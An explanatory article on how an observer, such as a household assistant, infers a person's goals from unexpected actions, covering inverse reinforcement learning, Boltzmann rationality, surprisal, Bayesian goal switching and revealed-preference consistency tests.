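# Inferring what a person wants from actions a model of them did not predict

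## What does it mean for an action to contradict a model of someone's goals?

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists have tried to build machines that can do it too, because a machine that helps someone needs some idea of what would help. The observer, human or machine, uses a model of the person to predict what they will do next. When the person does something else, their action is evidence that the model needs correcting. But the action is hard to interpret, because the observer may have assumed the wrong goal, the person may have planned badly, or the observer may have misunderstood the person's surroundings.

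Suppose a household assistant watches a woman named Maya step out of her study into a corridor, with the kitchen to the left and the front door to the right. It is eleven in the morning, when Maya usually makes coffee, so the assistant predicts that she will go to the kitchen, but she turns right.

### From goals to predictions

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting for reward. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as Maya standing at the study door. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left. A *reward function* represents her goals by giving a number for how much she values each state or action. For example, a reward function for coffee might give 10 for reaching the kitchen and subtract 1 for every step. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which she picks an action in each state.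 The assistant can observe the states and actions but never the reward function.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the problem of recovering the reward function from behaviour. The discussion site LessWrong phrases the question as "Looking at an agent acting, what are its goals?" and credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with first posing it in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior" and derived three algorithms for it. They also found that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal, a difficulty that remains today. For example, Maya's left turn could be optimal whether she wants coffee, wants a biscuit, or does not care where she goes.

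If the assistant assumes that Maya's actions are always optimal for her goal, then a right turn has zero probability if she is heading for the kitchen, and a single right turn rules out the kitchen permanently. An action can logically contradict a goal only under that assumption. People hesitate and take wrong turns, so an assistant built this way would often rule out a person's true goal.

What the observer needs is a *behavioural model*, meaning an assumed link from a person's goals and beliefs to their actions, that leaves room for error. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three that most IRL algorithms use. One is optimality. Another, maximal causal entropy, assumes that the person pursues reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. The third is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, in which a person picks each action with a probability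 that rises exponentially with its value:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, counting everything that follows if the person acts well afterwards, and the sum runs over all the actions available. The number β, the *rationality parameter*, sets how closely actions follow value. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach the optimal ones. (Skalse and Abate label β a temperature, but it behaves as the inverse of one, since a higher value means less noise.)

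Suppose a wrong turn adds two steps to Maya's route, one out and one back, and each step carries a penalty of 1. If she is heading to the kitchen and β is 1.47, she turns left with probability 0.95 and right with probability 0.05. If β is 3, the probability of a right turn falls to about 0.0025.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential form of the choice rule from two requirements. Better actions must have higher probability, and the odds between any two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of which other actions are available. With three or more actions, the odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, while the differences in value add. The only increasing function that turns these sums into products is the exponential, with β as a free constant. Pitis proposes the requirements as rules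 for designing agents, so the derivation is no evidence that Maya obeys them.

People may not always choose the way this model assumes. The model treats the odds between two options as independent of the other options, which fails when some options are near-duplicates. If the assistant's designer lists "turn right along the wall" and "turn right down the middle" as separate actions, the predicted probability that Maya goes right when she is heading for the kitchen rises from 0.05 to almost 0.10, though nothing about Maya has changed. Choices also fix only the product of β and the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward and doubling β leaves the predictions unchanged, so the assistant cannot tell mild preferences pursued carefully from strong ones pursued carelessly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that systems that learn from human choices,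 including those that train language models on people's comparisons of outputs, usually hold β fixed as a measure of overall noisiness. That single value then has to account for haste, fatigue and bias.

An assistant usually considers more than one possible goal. The set of goals it considers possible is its *hypothesis space*, and it updates the probability of each goal after each action using Bayes' rule. A goal's *posterior probability* is its probability given the evidence so far. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir showed how to compute a posterior distribution over reward functions by combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions.

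### How surprising is a right turn?

A *deviation* is an action to which the observer's current model of the person gave low probability. Calling an action a deviation here does not imply fault, though engineers also use the word for misconduct. *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025), a formal vocabulary for machines that work beside people, defines a deviation as an action that "diverges from an expected or prescribed sequence". Unlike a departure from a prescription, a departure from an expectation depends on the observer's forecast as well as the worker's conduct, so a poor forecast will produce one as readily as odd conduct will.

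The standard measure of a deviation's size is minus the logarithm of its probability, known as Shannon surprise or surprisal. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Maya's right turn has a surprisal of 3.0 nats at probability 0.05, and would have 6.0 at probability 0.0025. The observer has to choose how many nats make an action a deviation. Even a perfectly accurate assistant should see about five right turns over a hundred such mornings, all with Maya heading for the kitchen.

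An action can have a low probability under a model without contradicting it. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dart that lands at random on a board. The probability of its hitting any exact spot is tiny, but nobody is surprised by where it lands, because every other spot was just as improbable. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023) found the same problem on real roads when they compared the positions of nearby vehicles with forecasts that a learned model had made a second earlier. Surprisal stayed above zero even when a driver did the most likely thing, and its size depended on how finely the researchers divided the road into cells.

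Their remedy is to subtract the surprisal of the most likely outcome, which leaves the logarithm of the ratio of the highest probability of any outcome to the probability of what happened. The most likely action now scores zero. They tried the measure on a car that suddenly cut in and a car that braked hard in the middle of a turn. It peaked where it should, but two events are too few to test it well. Maya's right turn scores ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9 nats. Under Boltzmann-rational choice, the corrected score equals β times the value she gave up by not taking the best action, here 1.47 × 2. Wang and colleagues object that the correction requires an oracle that knows the most likely outcome. That objection is fair for the true distribution of events, but an assistant scoring Maya against its own forecast over a short list of actions can read the highest probability off the list.

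The surprise also depends on which probability goes into the logarithm. Suppose the assistant had put 0.8 on the kitchen and 0.2 on the front door, and that someone bound for the door turns right with probability 0.95. Under the kitchen goal, the right turn had probability 0.05, a surprise of 3.0 nats. Averaged over both goals, it had probability 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.23, a surprise of only 1.5 nats. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) distinguishes the surprise of an outcome under one known hypothesis from its surprise after averaging over all of them. The right turn is evidence against the kitchen, but the assistant's model as a whole allowed for it.

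Now suppose that Maya lies down on the corridor floor, an action with probability 0.001 under either goal. The surprise is 6.9 nats whichever way it is calculated. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sorts eighteen measures of surprise and separates those that score a failed prediction from those that score a change of belief. Here the prediction fails badly but the assistant's beliefs do not change. Because the action was equally improbable under both goals, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2. The assistant has learned nothing about which of the two goals is right, and it is more likely that Maya has a goal the model does not include.

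### Eight explanations of one turn

A surprise score measures how badly the forecast did and leaves the cause open. At least eight explanations fit Maya's right turn.

| Explanation | What happened in the corridor | A fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| A different goal | Maya never wanted coffee; she is going out for a walk. | Forget the kettle and unlock the door. |
| A changed goal | She set off for coffee, then remembered a parcel on the doorstep. | Help with the parcel, and expect her back for the coffee. |
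| A false belief | She wants coffee and thinks her mug is by the front door, when it is in the kitchen. | Tell her where the mug is. |
| Poor planning or weak will | She meant to cook lunch, put off the shopping all week, and now goes out for a takeaway. | Offer a reminder earlier in the week, if she wants reminders. |
| A slip | She is reading her phone and turns the wrong way. | Wait a second or two. |
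| An unknown option or obstacle | A ladder blocks the left end of the corridor, so she walks round through the garden. | Correct the map and keep the goal. |
| A message to the observer | She hears the assistant start the kettle and walks pointedly away from it. | Turn the kettle off. |
| A missing concern | Her father is asleep beside the kitchen, and the assistant's model has no entry for other people's sleep. | Ask her, and widen the set of goals. |

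Maya still wants coffee in the examples of the false belief, the ladder and the slip. An assistant that rules out coffee whenever she does something it didn't predict will therefore fail her in some of the cases where she most needs help.

The same movement can be explained by different goals. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person sat on a stool feeding a chimpanzee, with a second bucket of food some metres away. When the person stood up and turned towards the bucket, the chimpanzees rushed there first. They stayed where they were for longer if a call had just come over a walkie-talkie lying in that direction, or if somebody had thrown a clipboard that fell short there. The person made the same movement each time, but the goal the chimpanzees apparently saw in it depended on what had just happened.

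Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, give the example of someone who takes a drug that most people know to be useless. The person may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. A friend would offer information if they guessed the first explanation, but say nothing if they guessed the last. An observer can account for a mistaken belief by letting the probability of an action depend on both the person's goal and their beliefs. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) does this with a behavioural model that evaluates each plan from the state the person believes they are in. Such a model would expect a coffee-drinker who thinks her mug is by the front door to walk towards the door.

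Ellis and colleagues adopt the psychologist James Reason's division of errors into slips of execution, lapses of memory, mistakes in the plan itself and deliberate violations. They argue that a machine has to tell a slip from a violation before it can respond sensibly. How long an error lasts is one clue to its type. In an example from *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), someone who leaves home without their keys has probably slipped if they turn back after one step, but more likely planned badly if they get as far as the bus stop.

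Boltzmann-rational choice handles the bus stop example poorly because it treats errors as independent at each step, so a long walk the wrong way requires many separate errors in the same direction. In one of Alanqary and colleagues' puzzles, a figure in a maze used up a key on the way to a red gem and so locked itself out of reaching it. People watching still named the red gem as the goal, while a Boltzmann model shifted probability towards a yellow gem that the figure could still reach. People develop this skill early. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, cite evidence that eighteen-month-old infants offer help to adults whose plans have failed.

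In other cases, the observer is the one who lacks knowledge. *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment* (2026) uses the example of a person posting a letter in front of someone who has never heard of a mail service. Guessing at the sender's beliefs won't help the observer until they learn what happens to letters in that box. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study an observer who is wrong about which options the person had, such as a robot that watches a shopper pick out a packet of peanuts. In the extreme case, the shopper's true preferences would rank the chosen item worst on the robot's mistaken list of options, so the robot infers the opposite of those preferences.

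*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often these causes occur. The researchers recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played video games that came without instructions. Across 144 completed games, they counted 15 firm but false conclusions about the rules, 136 slips in which a player's input was not the one they intended, and 1,002 attempts that failed to reach the player's goal. About 9 per cent of actions served only to gather information, and an observer who considered only ways of winning as possible goals would have found those actions baffling.

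The proportions will not transfer to a corridor. The games hid their rules on purpose, the dataset leaves out games that players abandoned, and players did not voice every belief, so 15 is probably too low. Still, failed attempts outnumbered slips by seven to one, which is a problem for any behavioural model whose only source of error is random noise. Liu and colleagues needed the spoken commentary to sort the actions, because a player who keeps pushing the same object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution, or persisting in a mistake.

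## How much should one surprising action change the estimate of a person's goal?

Maya's right turn should change an assistant's estimate of her goal a lot if the assistant assumes she walks straight to whatever she wants, and hardly at all if it assumes she wanders. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the change once the assistant has settled how likely each goal was before the turn and how reliably Maya pursues her goal.

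Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with a woman who is walking down a street, then stops, turns and runs back. She may be erratic, she may have changed her destination, or she may have finished an errand the onlooker didn't know about, such as posting a letter. The paper gives each explanation its own mathematical model, and her turn changes the estimate of her goal by a different amount in each.

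### Planning in reverse

In the method Baker and colleagues call inverse planning, the observer starts with a description of where the walls are, which moves are possible and the penalty for each move. For each goal under consideration, the observer solves the person's planning problem to find the value of each move from each position, then converts those values into probabilities by assuming Boltzmann-rational choice. When the person moves, the observer takes the probability of that move under each goal, multiplies it by the goal's prior probability, and rescales the results to add up to one.

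Suppose the assistant gives the kitchen a prior probability of 0.9 and the front door 0.1. At each step, a move towards Maya's goal is worth 1 and a move away from it is worth 0. (On this scale, β = 3 describes nearly the same Maya as β = 1.47 did when a wrong turn cost her two steps.) If she wants the door, she turns right with probability e^β/(1 + e^β). If she wants the kitchen, she turns right with probability 1/(1 + e^β). The denominators cancel:

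$$\frac{P(\text{door}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{kitchen}\mid\text{right})}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{door})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{kitchen})}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times e^{\beta}$$

Turning right multiplies the odds of "door" by e^β. At β = 1 the probability of the door rises from 0.10 to 0.23, and the kitchen remains the better guess. At β = 3 it rises to 0.69. At β = 0 it stays at 0.10, because someone who moves at random is as likely to turn right when she wants coffee as when she wants to go out.

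Each further step to the right multiplies the odds again, adding β to the log odds. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, keep the same running total but use a language model instead of a planner to estimate how probable each action was. They tested the system on questions about 134 videos of a simulated person searching a flat for household objects. It answered 81.3 per cent correctly, compared with 93.0 per cent for people. Because the addition is trivial, the quality of such a system depends on its probability estimates.

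People draw conclusions about a goal from a single action. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 participants saw an agent's action on a set of coloured blocks and judged which of two finished arrangements it was trying to build. Across these trials and others in which people inferred actions, the computational model's answers correlated with people's at 0.88, more closely than a simple heuristic's did.

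### From a list of goals to every possible reward

Inverse planning as described so far needs a short list of goals. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir apply the same rule to whole reward functions. The observer chooses a prior over the reward of every state. This prior can be uniform if the observer has no idea what matters to the person, or it can put most rewards near zero if only a few states matter in the task. The observer then multiplies the prior by a Boltzmann likelihood for each observed action.

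The posterior covers too many reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, holds one candidate reward function at a time and proposes a small change to it. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability, and otherwise accepts with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old. A change that cuts the probability to a tenth therefore has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance. After enough steps, the candidates it has visited approximate the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that an agent can minimise its expected loss under this uncertainty by planning for the average of the reward functions.

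One action is less decisive when the observer considers more possible goals. Maya's right turn raises the estimated reward of the front door, but also of the coat rack, the hall mirror and anything else in that direction. The observer can infer the direction of her goal from the turn, but needs more evidence to identify the goal itself.

The method was slow for years because it had to solve the planning problem again for each new candidate reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by estimating the values of actions first, then computing the rewards from them in a single step. In tests on 100 random grids, with five short demonstrations in each, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier fast method. Intervals that are too narrow matter here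 because the posterior after one action becomes the prior for the next, so an overconfident observer reacts too little to the next surprise. But the grid demonstrations came from the same Boltzmann rule that the paper's method assumes, with β = 2, so the good calibration may not carry over to people.

Ramachandran and Amir make two simplifications that affect how an observer interprets a surprising action. They assume that the person's policy never changes, which rules out a change of mind. They also treat β as known, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the probabilities should depend on β too and say they fix it for simplicity.

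### When noise absorbs the surprise

Suppose the assistant is unsure of β and assigns equal probability to Maya acting purposefully this morning (β = 3) and acting at random (β = 0). It now has four hypotheses to update.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a right turn | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, purposeful | 0.45 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| Door, purposeful | 0.05 | 0.953 | 0.149 |
| Kitchen, at random | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.705 |
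| Door, at random | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.078 |

The probability of "door" is the sum of the two door rows, 0.23, and the probability that Maya is acting at random has risen from 0.50 to 0.78. An assistant certain that β = 3 would have put the door at 0.69 after the same turn. This assistant's estimate is lower because it can also explain the turn as random. Maya probably wanted coffee, so she was unlikely to turn right if she was acting purposefully, but she had an even chance of doing so if she was acting at random.

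A few more steps would test that explanation. If Maya keeps going right, the probability that her goal is the door reaches 0.34 after the second step, 0.47 after the third and 0.61 after the fourth. A random walker would take four right steps in a row only one time in sixteen. If she instead goes right and then left, the probability that she is moving at random rises further. People seem to wait for this kind of confirmation. In the treasure-hunt game of *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, players often watched another character for one or two steps longer than the best-fitting model did. The researchers suggest that players allowed for the last move having been a mistake, but they did not test this.

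Whether the assistant *should* attribute the surprise to noise depends on where its even odds on randomness came from. Even odds would be reasonable for a stranger, or for Maya with a fever, but they are hard to defend if the assistant has seen her turn left on all ten previous mornings. Suppose that β is a lasting trait of hers and that her goal each morning is a fresh draw, with a 0.9 probability of being the kitchen. Ten left turns then make purposeful behaviour about 230 times as likely as random behaviour. If she turns right on the eleventh morning, the probability that her goal is the door is 0.68, and the probability that she is acting randomly is below 0.02. An assistant that returns to even odds on β each day ignores its best evidence about how to interpret her actions.

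Even with a well-founded β, the Boltzmann rule treats a single action as very strong evidence when mistakes carry a large penalty. If the penalty for a wrong turn is 5 instead of 1, then at β = 3 one right turn multiplies the odds of the door by e^15, or about 3.3 million. One step would make the assistant practically certain, which is odd because people reading their phones take wrong turns even when the penalty is large. Alanqary and colleagues also model another kind of slip, in which the person intends one action but, with a small fixed probability, carries out a different one at random. If that probability is 0.05 and there are two directions to choose from, a right turn multiplies the odds by at most 19, however large the penalty. This raises the probability of the door to at most 0.68. Some such limit seems sensible for any single action that a person could perform by accident.

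Random noise is the wrong explanation for a mistake the person would repeat, such as carefully carrying out a bad plan. Because noise can partly explain almost any action, it also hides evidence that the person's true goal is not among the candidates being considered.

### When the goal may have changed

Suppose the assistant is now sure that β = 1 and starts with even priors. Maya takes ten steps towards the kitchen, hesitates, and starts walking back towards the front door. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal weighs every step equally, so ten steps back only cancel the first ten. It favours the door only after an eleventh step back, and she may be outside by then.

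The alternative is to assume that the goal can change between steps. Before each new action, the assistant moves 5 per cent of each goal's probability to the other, then applies Bayes' rule as before. After the ten steps towards the kitchen, it gives the kitchen a probability of 0.97. The contrary steps lower this to 0.82, then 0.57, then 0.32, so it favours the door after three. The exact switching rate isn't critical, since with a 1 per cent chance of switching per step, the assistant favours the door after four.

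The gap between the two observers widens as Maya's walk gets longer. After a hundred steps towards the kitchen, the fixed-goal observer would need a hundred and one steps the other way before it favoured a different goal, while the switching observer would still need only three. The drawback is that the switching observer's confidence in the kitchen levels off at about 0.97, and one wrong step lowers it by fifteen percentage points. At β = 1 Maya takes 27 per cent of her steps the wrong way, so about one in fifty runs of three steps will look like a change of goal when she still wants coffee.

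A switching observer also discards old evidence indiscriminately, though some of it remains useful after a goal changes. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, give the example of chopped vegetables, which could go into a salad or a stew. Their robot declares a change of goal when none of the sets of past actions it is tracking fits any of its recipes. It then looks for earlier actions that could belong to a new recipe. They tested it with a simulated cook who could switch between any two of 30 recipes. After a switch, the robot found the new recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps than a Bayesian filter that allowed for switching but relied on a short history, even when the cook made a mistake on one step in ten.

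That result does not show that explicit detection beats Bayesian updating, because the robot using explicit detection also chose actions that would make the cook's next move more informative, while the robot using the filter did not. Ghose and colleagues accept that Bayesian inference does not have to wait passively for evidence. The physical demonstration was a single case, with one of the researchers as the cook. The cook began a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The explicit detection method detected the change quickly, while the filter did not identify the new goal until the last step.

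### Do people allow for a change of mind?

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which of these assumptions human observers make. In the first, 16 people watched animations of a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with three goals marked A, B and C. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway along the dot's path, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of a fixed-goal model, a switching model, a model that allowed one subgoal on the way to the final goal, and a simple rule based only on the latest step.

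The most telling trials involved a wall with a gap in it. The gap was the short way to B, so when the dot went around the wall instead, people thought B less likely. Just past the wall, the latest steps pointed equally towards A and B, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The latest-step rule failed to predict this because it ignored earlier steps. When the dot then turned towards B, people switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model didn't reproduce that switch, since it still counted all the earlier steps in favour of A. Only the switching model captured both judgments well.

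In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete journeys to a visible goal and then judged which of two paths the alien would take from a new starting place. The correlations with people's judgments were as follows.

| Model | Goal now | Goal at an earlier point | Future path |
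|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Switching goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The fixed-goal model did worst in every column. The evidence that people use a long memory is weaker than the first column might suggest, because a rule with no memory scored 0.96. The difference between 0.96 and 0.97 was statistically significant but came mostly from the trials with the gap.

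The third experiment shows that switching goals is the wrong explanation for some detours. When the alien repeatedly went out of its way through the same spot from different starting places, people expected it to do so again. The switching model treated each detour as a separate change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes. If Maya passes the front door on her way to coffee every morning, whichever room she starts from, she is probably picking up the post. A single detour is weak evidence of such an errand. A large detour is stronger evidence than a small one, because a model with one simple goal has to attribute more steps to chance.

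Baker and colleagues also calculated how well each model explained the paths, without using the participants' responses. In each experiment, the model that explained the paths best also agreed best with the participants. The researchers suggest that people infer the kind of goal as well as the specific goal, although three experiments are limited evidence for this.

The fitted numbers don't measure how often goals change. The best-fitting chance of a change was 0.25 per step in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, which used the same mazes but asked a different question. A model can also agree with human observers and still be wrong about the goal. Baker and colleagues drew each path by picking one destination and one route, so the dot that went around the wall and then turned to B had been going to B from the start. People mistook the detour for a change of mind, which was reasonable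 given what they knew about how sensible creatures move.

### Why zero is different from very small

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each goal, so a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the person does. If the assistant had given the front door a prior of zero, even seeing Maya walk out and drive away would not change its estimate. With a prior of one in a million, five steps to the right would be enough, at β = 3, to make the door the most likely goal, with a probability of 0.77.

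A zero likelihood later on has the same effect, so an assistant that assumes Maya never makes mistakes will permanently rule out the door as her original goal after one accidental left turn. Allowing for a change of goal only partly fixes this. The door can become a possible current goal again, because the model reassigns some probability to it at every step, but the probability that she wanted the door all along stays at zero.

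Designers seldom set these probabilities to zero on purpose. A fixed-goal model gives zero probability to a change of goal, but its designer may have thought of this as leaving out a complication. Leaving a goal off the list of possible goals also gives it zero probability. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the list for each new situation from a description of it, and a Bayesian program then does the inference. An engineer doesn't have to foresee every situation, but the program still cannot infer a goal that the language model left out.

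The probabilities of the remaining goals still add up to one even when none of them fits the action well. Some goal therefore always looks most likely, and the observer has to attribute the misfit to something else. In the first maze experiment, the switching model matched people's judgments best with β at 2.0. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind and did best with β at 0.5, which treats the aliens as far more erratic.

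## What can be learned from choices that contradict one another?

So far the assistant has compared each of Maya's actions with a forecast. It can also compare her actions with each other, which requires no forecast. If she takes coffee over tea on Monday and tea over coffee on Tuesday, no fixed ranking of drinks explains both choices. Either her preferences changed, she made a mistake, or the assistant has described her options wrongly.

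### Purchases that no fixed preference explains

Economists have studied contradictory choices since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases alone. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another *reveals a preference* for the basket she bought. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that she never reveal the opposite preference on another occasion.

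| | Price of coffee, biscuits | Maya buys | She pays | The other week's basket would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1, 2 | 1 coffee, 2 biscuits | 5 | 4 |
| Week 2 | 2, 1 | 2 coffees, 1 biscuit | 5 | 4 |

In week 1 she could have bought the week 2 basket and had 1 left to spend on more goods. If she prefers more to less, she must strictly prefer the week 1 basket. The same reasoning for week 2 gives the opposite preference.

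The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* extends the test to chains. If Maya's purchases reveal a preference for A over B and for B over C, she passes only if she never buys C when A would have been cheaper. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite record of purchases passes this test exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains all of it. A utility function is the economist's reward function for baskets, and here it must always value more goods above fewer. Hal Varian developed a practical procedure from the theorem in 1982. Because the theorem assumes nothing else about Maya's tastes, her two weeks of shopping rule out every fixed utility function of this kind.

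A record can also pass because the test was too easy. If Maya had 5 to spend in week 1 and 50 in week 2, she could not have afforded her week 2 basket in week 1, so no pair of purchases could have contradicted each other.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly a record fails. His *efficiency index* counts a purchase as evidence of preference only if the rejected basket would have cost less than some fraction e of what the shopper paid. For Maya, each purchase reveals a strict preference when

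$$5e > 4, \quad\text{that is, when } e > 0.8.$$

At e = 0.8 both strict preferences disappear, and so does the contradiction. The index is the highest e that removes every contradiction (strictly, the limit of the values that do), so Maya's is 0.8. The index measures the contradiction in money. Maya paid 10 over the two weeks, but could have bought the same two baskets for 8 by buying each in the other week. Choi, Kariv and colleagues interpret the gap between the index and 1 as an upper bound on the share of income a person wastes through inconsistent choices.

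One bad cycle in a year of careful shopping is enough to set the index, which does not count contradictions. Removing a cycle's weakest link removes the whole cycle. If the rejected basket had cost 4.9 in week 2 instead of 4, Maya's index would have been 0.98.

"Waste" is also only one interpretation of such a record. According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026), the shopper may have stable preferences and pursue them badly, or she may pursue them perfectly while they change between purchases. The same axiom characterises both readings, so purchases alone cannot show which is correct. Crawford and Pless measure inefficiency because they can calculate it from prices, whereas measuring a change of preference would require knowing the preferences.

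### How often people break the axioms

Most people contradict themselves a little. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They had records of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months, and gave the same customers 22 experimental tasks. In each task, the customer divided 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, could pay out.

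| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average efficiency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People who beat their own reshuffled choices | 77% | 23% |

The average scores are nearly the same, but the supermarket's 0.946 is weak evidence that a shopper is maximising anything. For the last row, Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets, shuffled which division of spending went with which budget, and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than at least 95 per cent of the shuffled ones. Most people passed this test in the experiment, but most failed it in the supermarket.

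Customers' scores in the two settings also had a correlation close to zero. Within the supermarket, scores from different pairs of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. Nitsch et al. (2022) likewise found low reliability in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. An assistant that estimated β from how carefully Maya spends tokens would therefore have little reason to use the same β for her groceries.

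The scores also depend on how finely the researcher divides the purchases. Crawford and Pless used daily purchases by 1,664 Danish households, with every barcode as a separate product, and found an average index of 0.51. Earlier studies that used monthly totals reported 0.97 and 0.99. More observations give more chances for a contradiction, and Crawford and Pless argue that monthly totals hide real inefficiency. They also found that households reporting stress or worry scored higher than others in similar circumstances, which they take as evidence that the index measures something about people rather than a quirk of the data.

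Even so, it is hard to believe that the average household wastes half its grocery budget. On a typical shopping day, a household buys about eight of the roughly 490 products it buys over the year, so the researchers had to fill in 98 per cent of the prices from prices recorded on other occasions. In their model, a household can aim for a better basket on one day than on another, but its ranking of baskets has to stay the same. A family with a full freezer ranks baskets differently from one with an empty freezer, and the index would count that difference as inefficiency.

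### Declining the last slice of cake

The freezer is an example of a more general objection. Suppose the assistant offers Maya a plate with one slice of cake and she declines it. The next day the plate has two slices and she takes one. Adding an option that she did not take changed her choice from nothing to cake, which violates the weak axiom. But Maya declined the first day because she thought it would be impolite to take the last slice.

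In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen used an example about apples to argue that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) discusses another of his examples, in which a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea. The guest accepts, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered cocaine as well. The guest's choice would change because the extra option changes what the guest believes about the host, not because of manners.

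The philosopher John Broome described a traveller called Maurice, whose preferences form a circle. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. The circle disappears if staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains count as different outcomes. Maurice then ranks the first of these highest, followed by Rome, the mountains, and staying at home out of cowardice.

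But redescribing the options can make anyone's choices consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, an investor who cares only about returns. Herb picks Fiat over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. He can make his choices consistent by splitting Fiat into two options, "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". Broome concluded that if every redescription is allowed, the requirement to be consistent doesn't rule out any choices.

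That reply is correct about unlimited redescription, which is a worse problem for an observer than for a philosopher because it leaves the observer without evidence. If every option counts as new whenever its alternatives change, then three options compared in pairs become six, each appearing in only one choice, and nothing Maya did yesterday is evidence about what she will do today. But the reply does not show that the original description was right. An assistant that ignores politeness will wrongly conclude from a single slice that Maya dislikes cake.

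Philosophers have looked for a rule that allows Maurice's redescription and forbids Herb's. Broome's own rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice seems to qualify as such a difference. Filipović imagines a Maurice who would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly qualifies, the observer must already know whether it makes the evening worse in a way that matters, which the rule was supposed to settle.

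James Dreier proposed asking Maurice to compare outcomes that nobody could offer him as a choice, such as mountaineering and an evening at home after turning down Rome. If he ranks the evening higher, his circular preferences reflect something he cares about. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects with the example of a traveller who makes the same three choices because Rome makes her homesick whenever she could have stayed in. Her reason is as good as Maurice's, but it doesn't imply the ranking Dreier asks about. Filipović thinks that all such rules fail and suggests accepting that transitivity is required in some domains but not in others.

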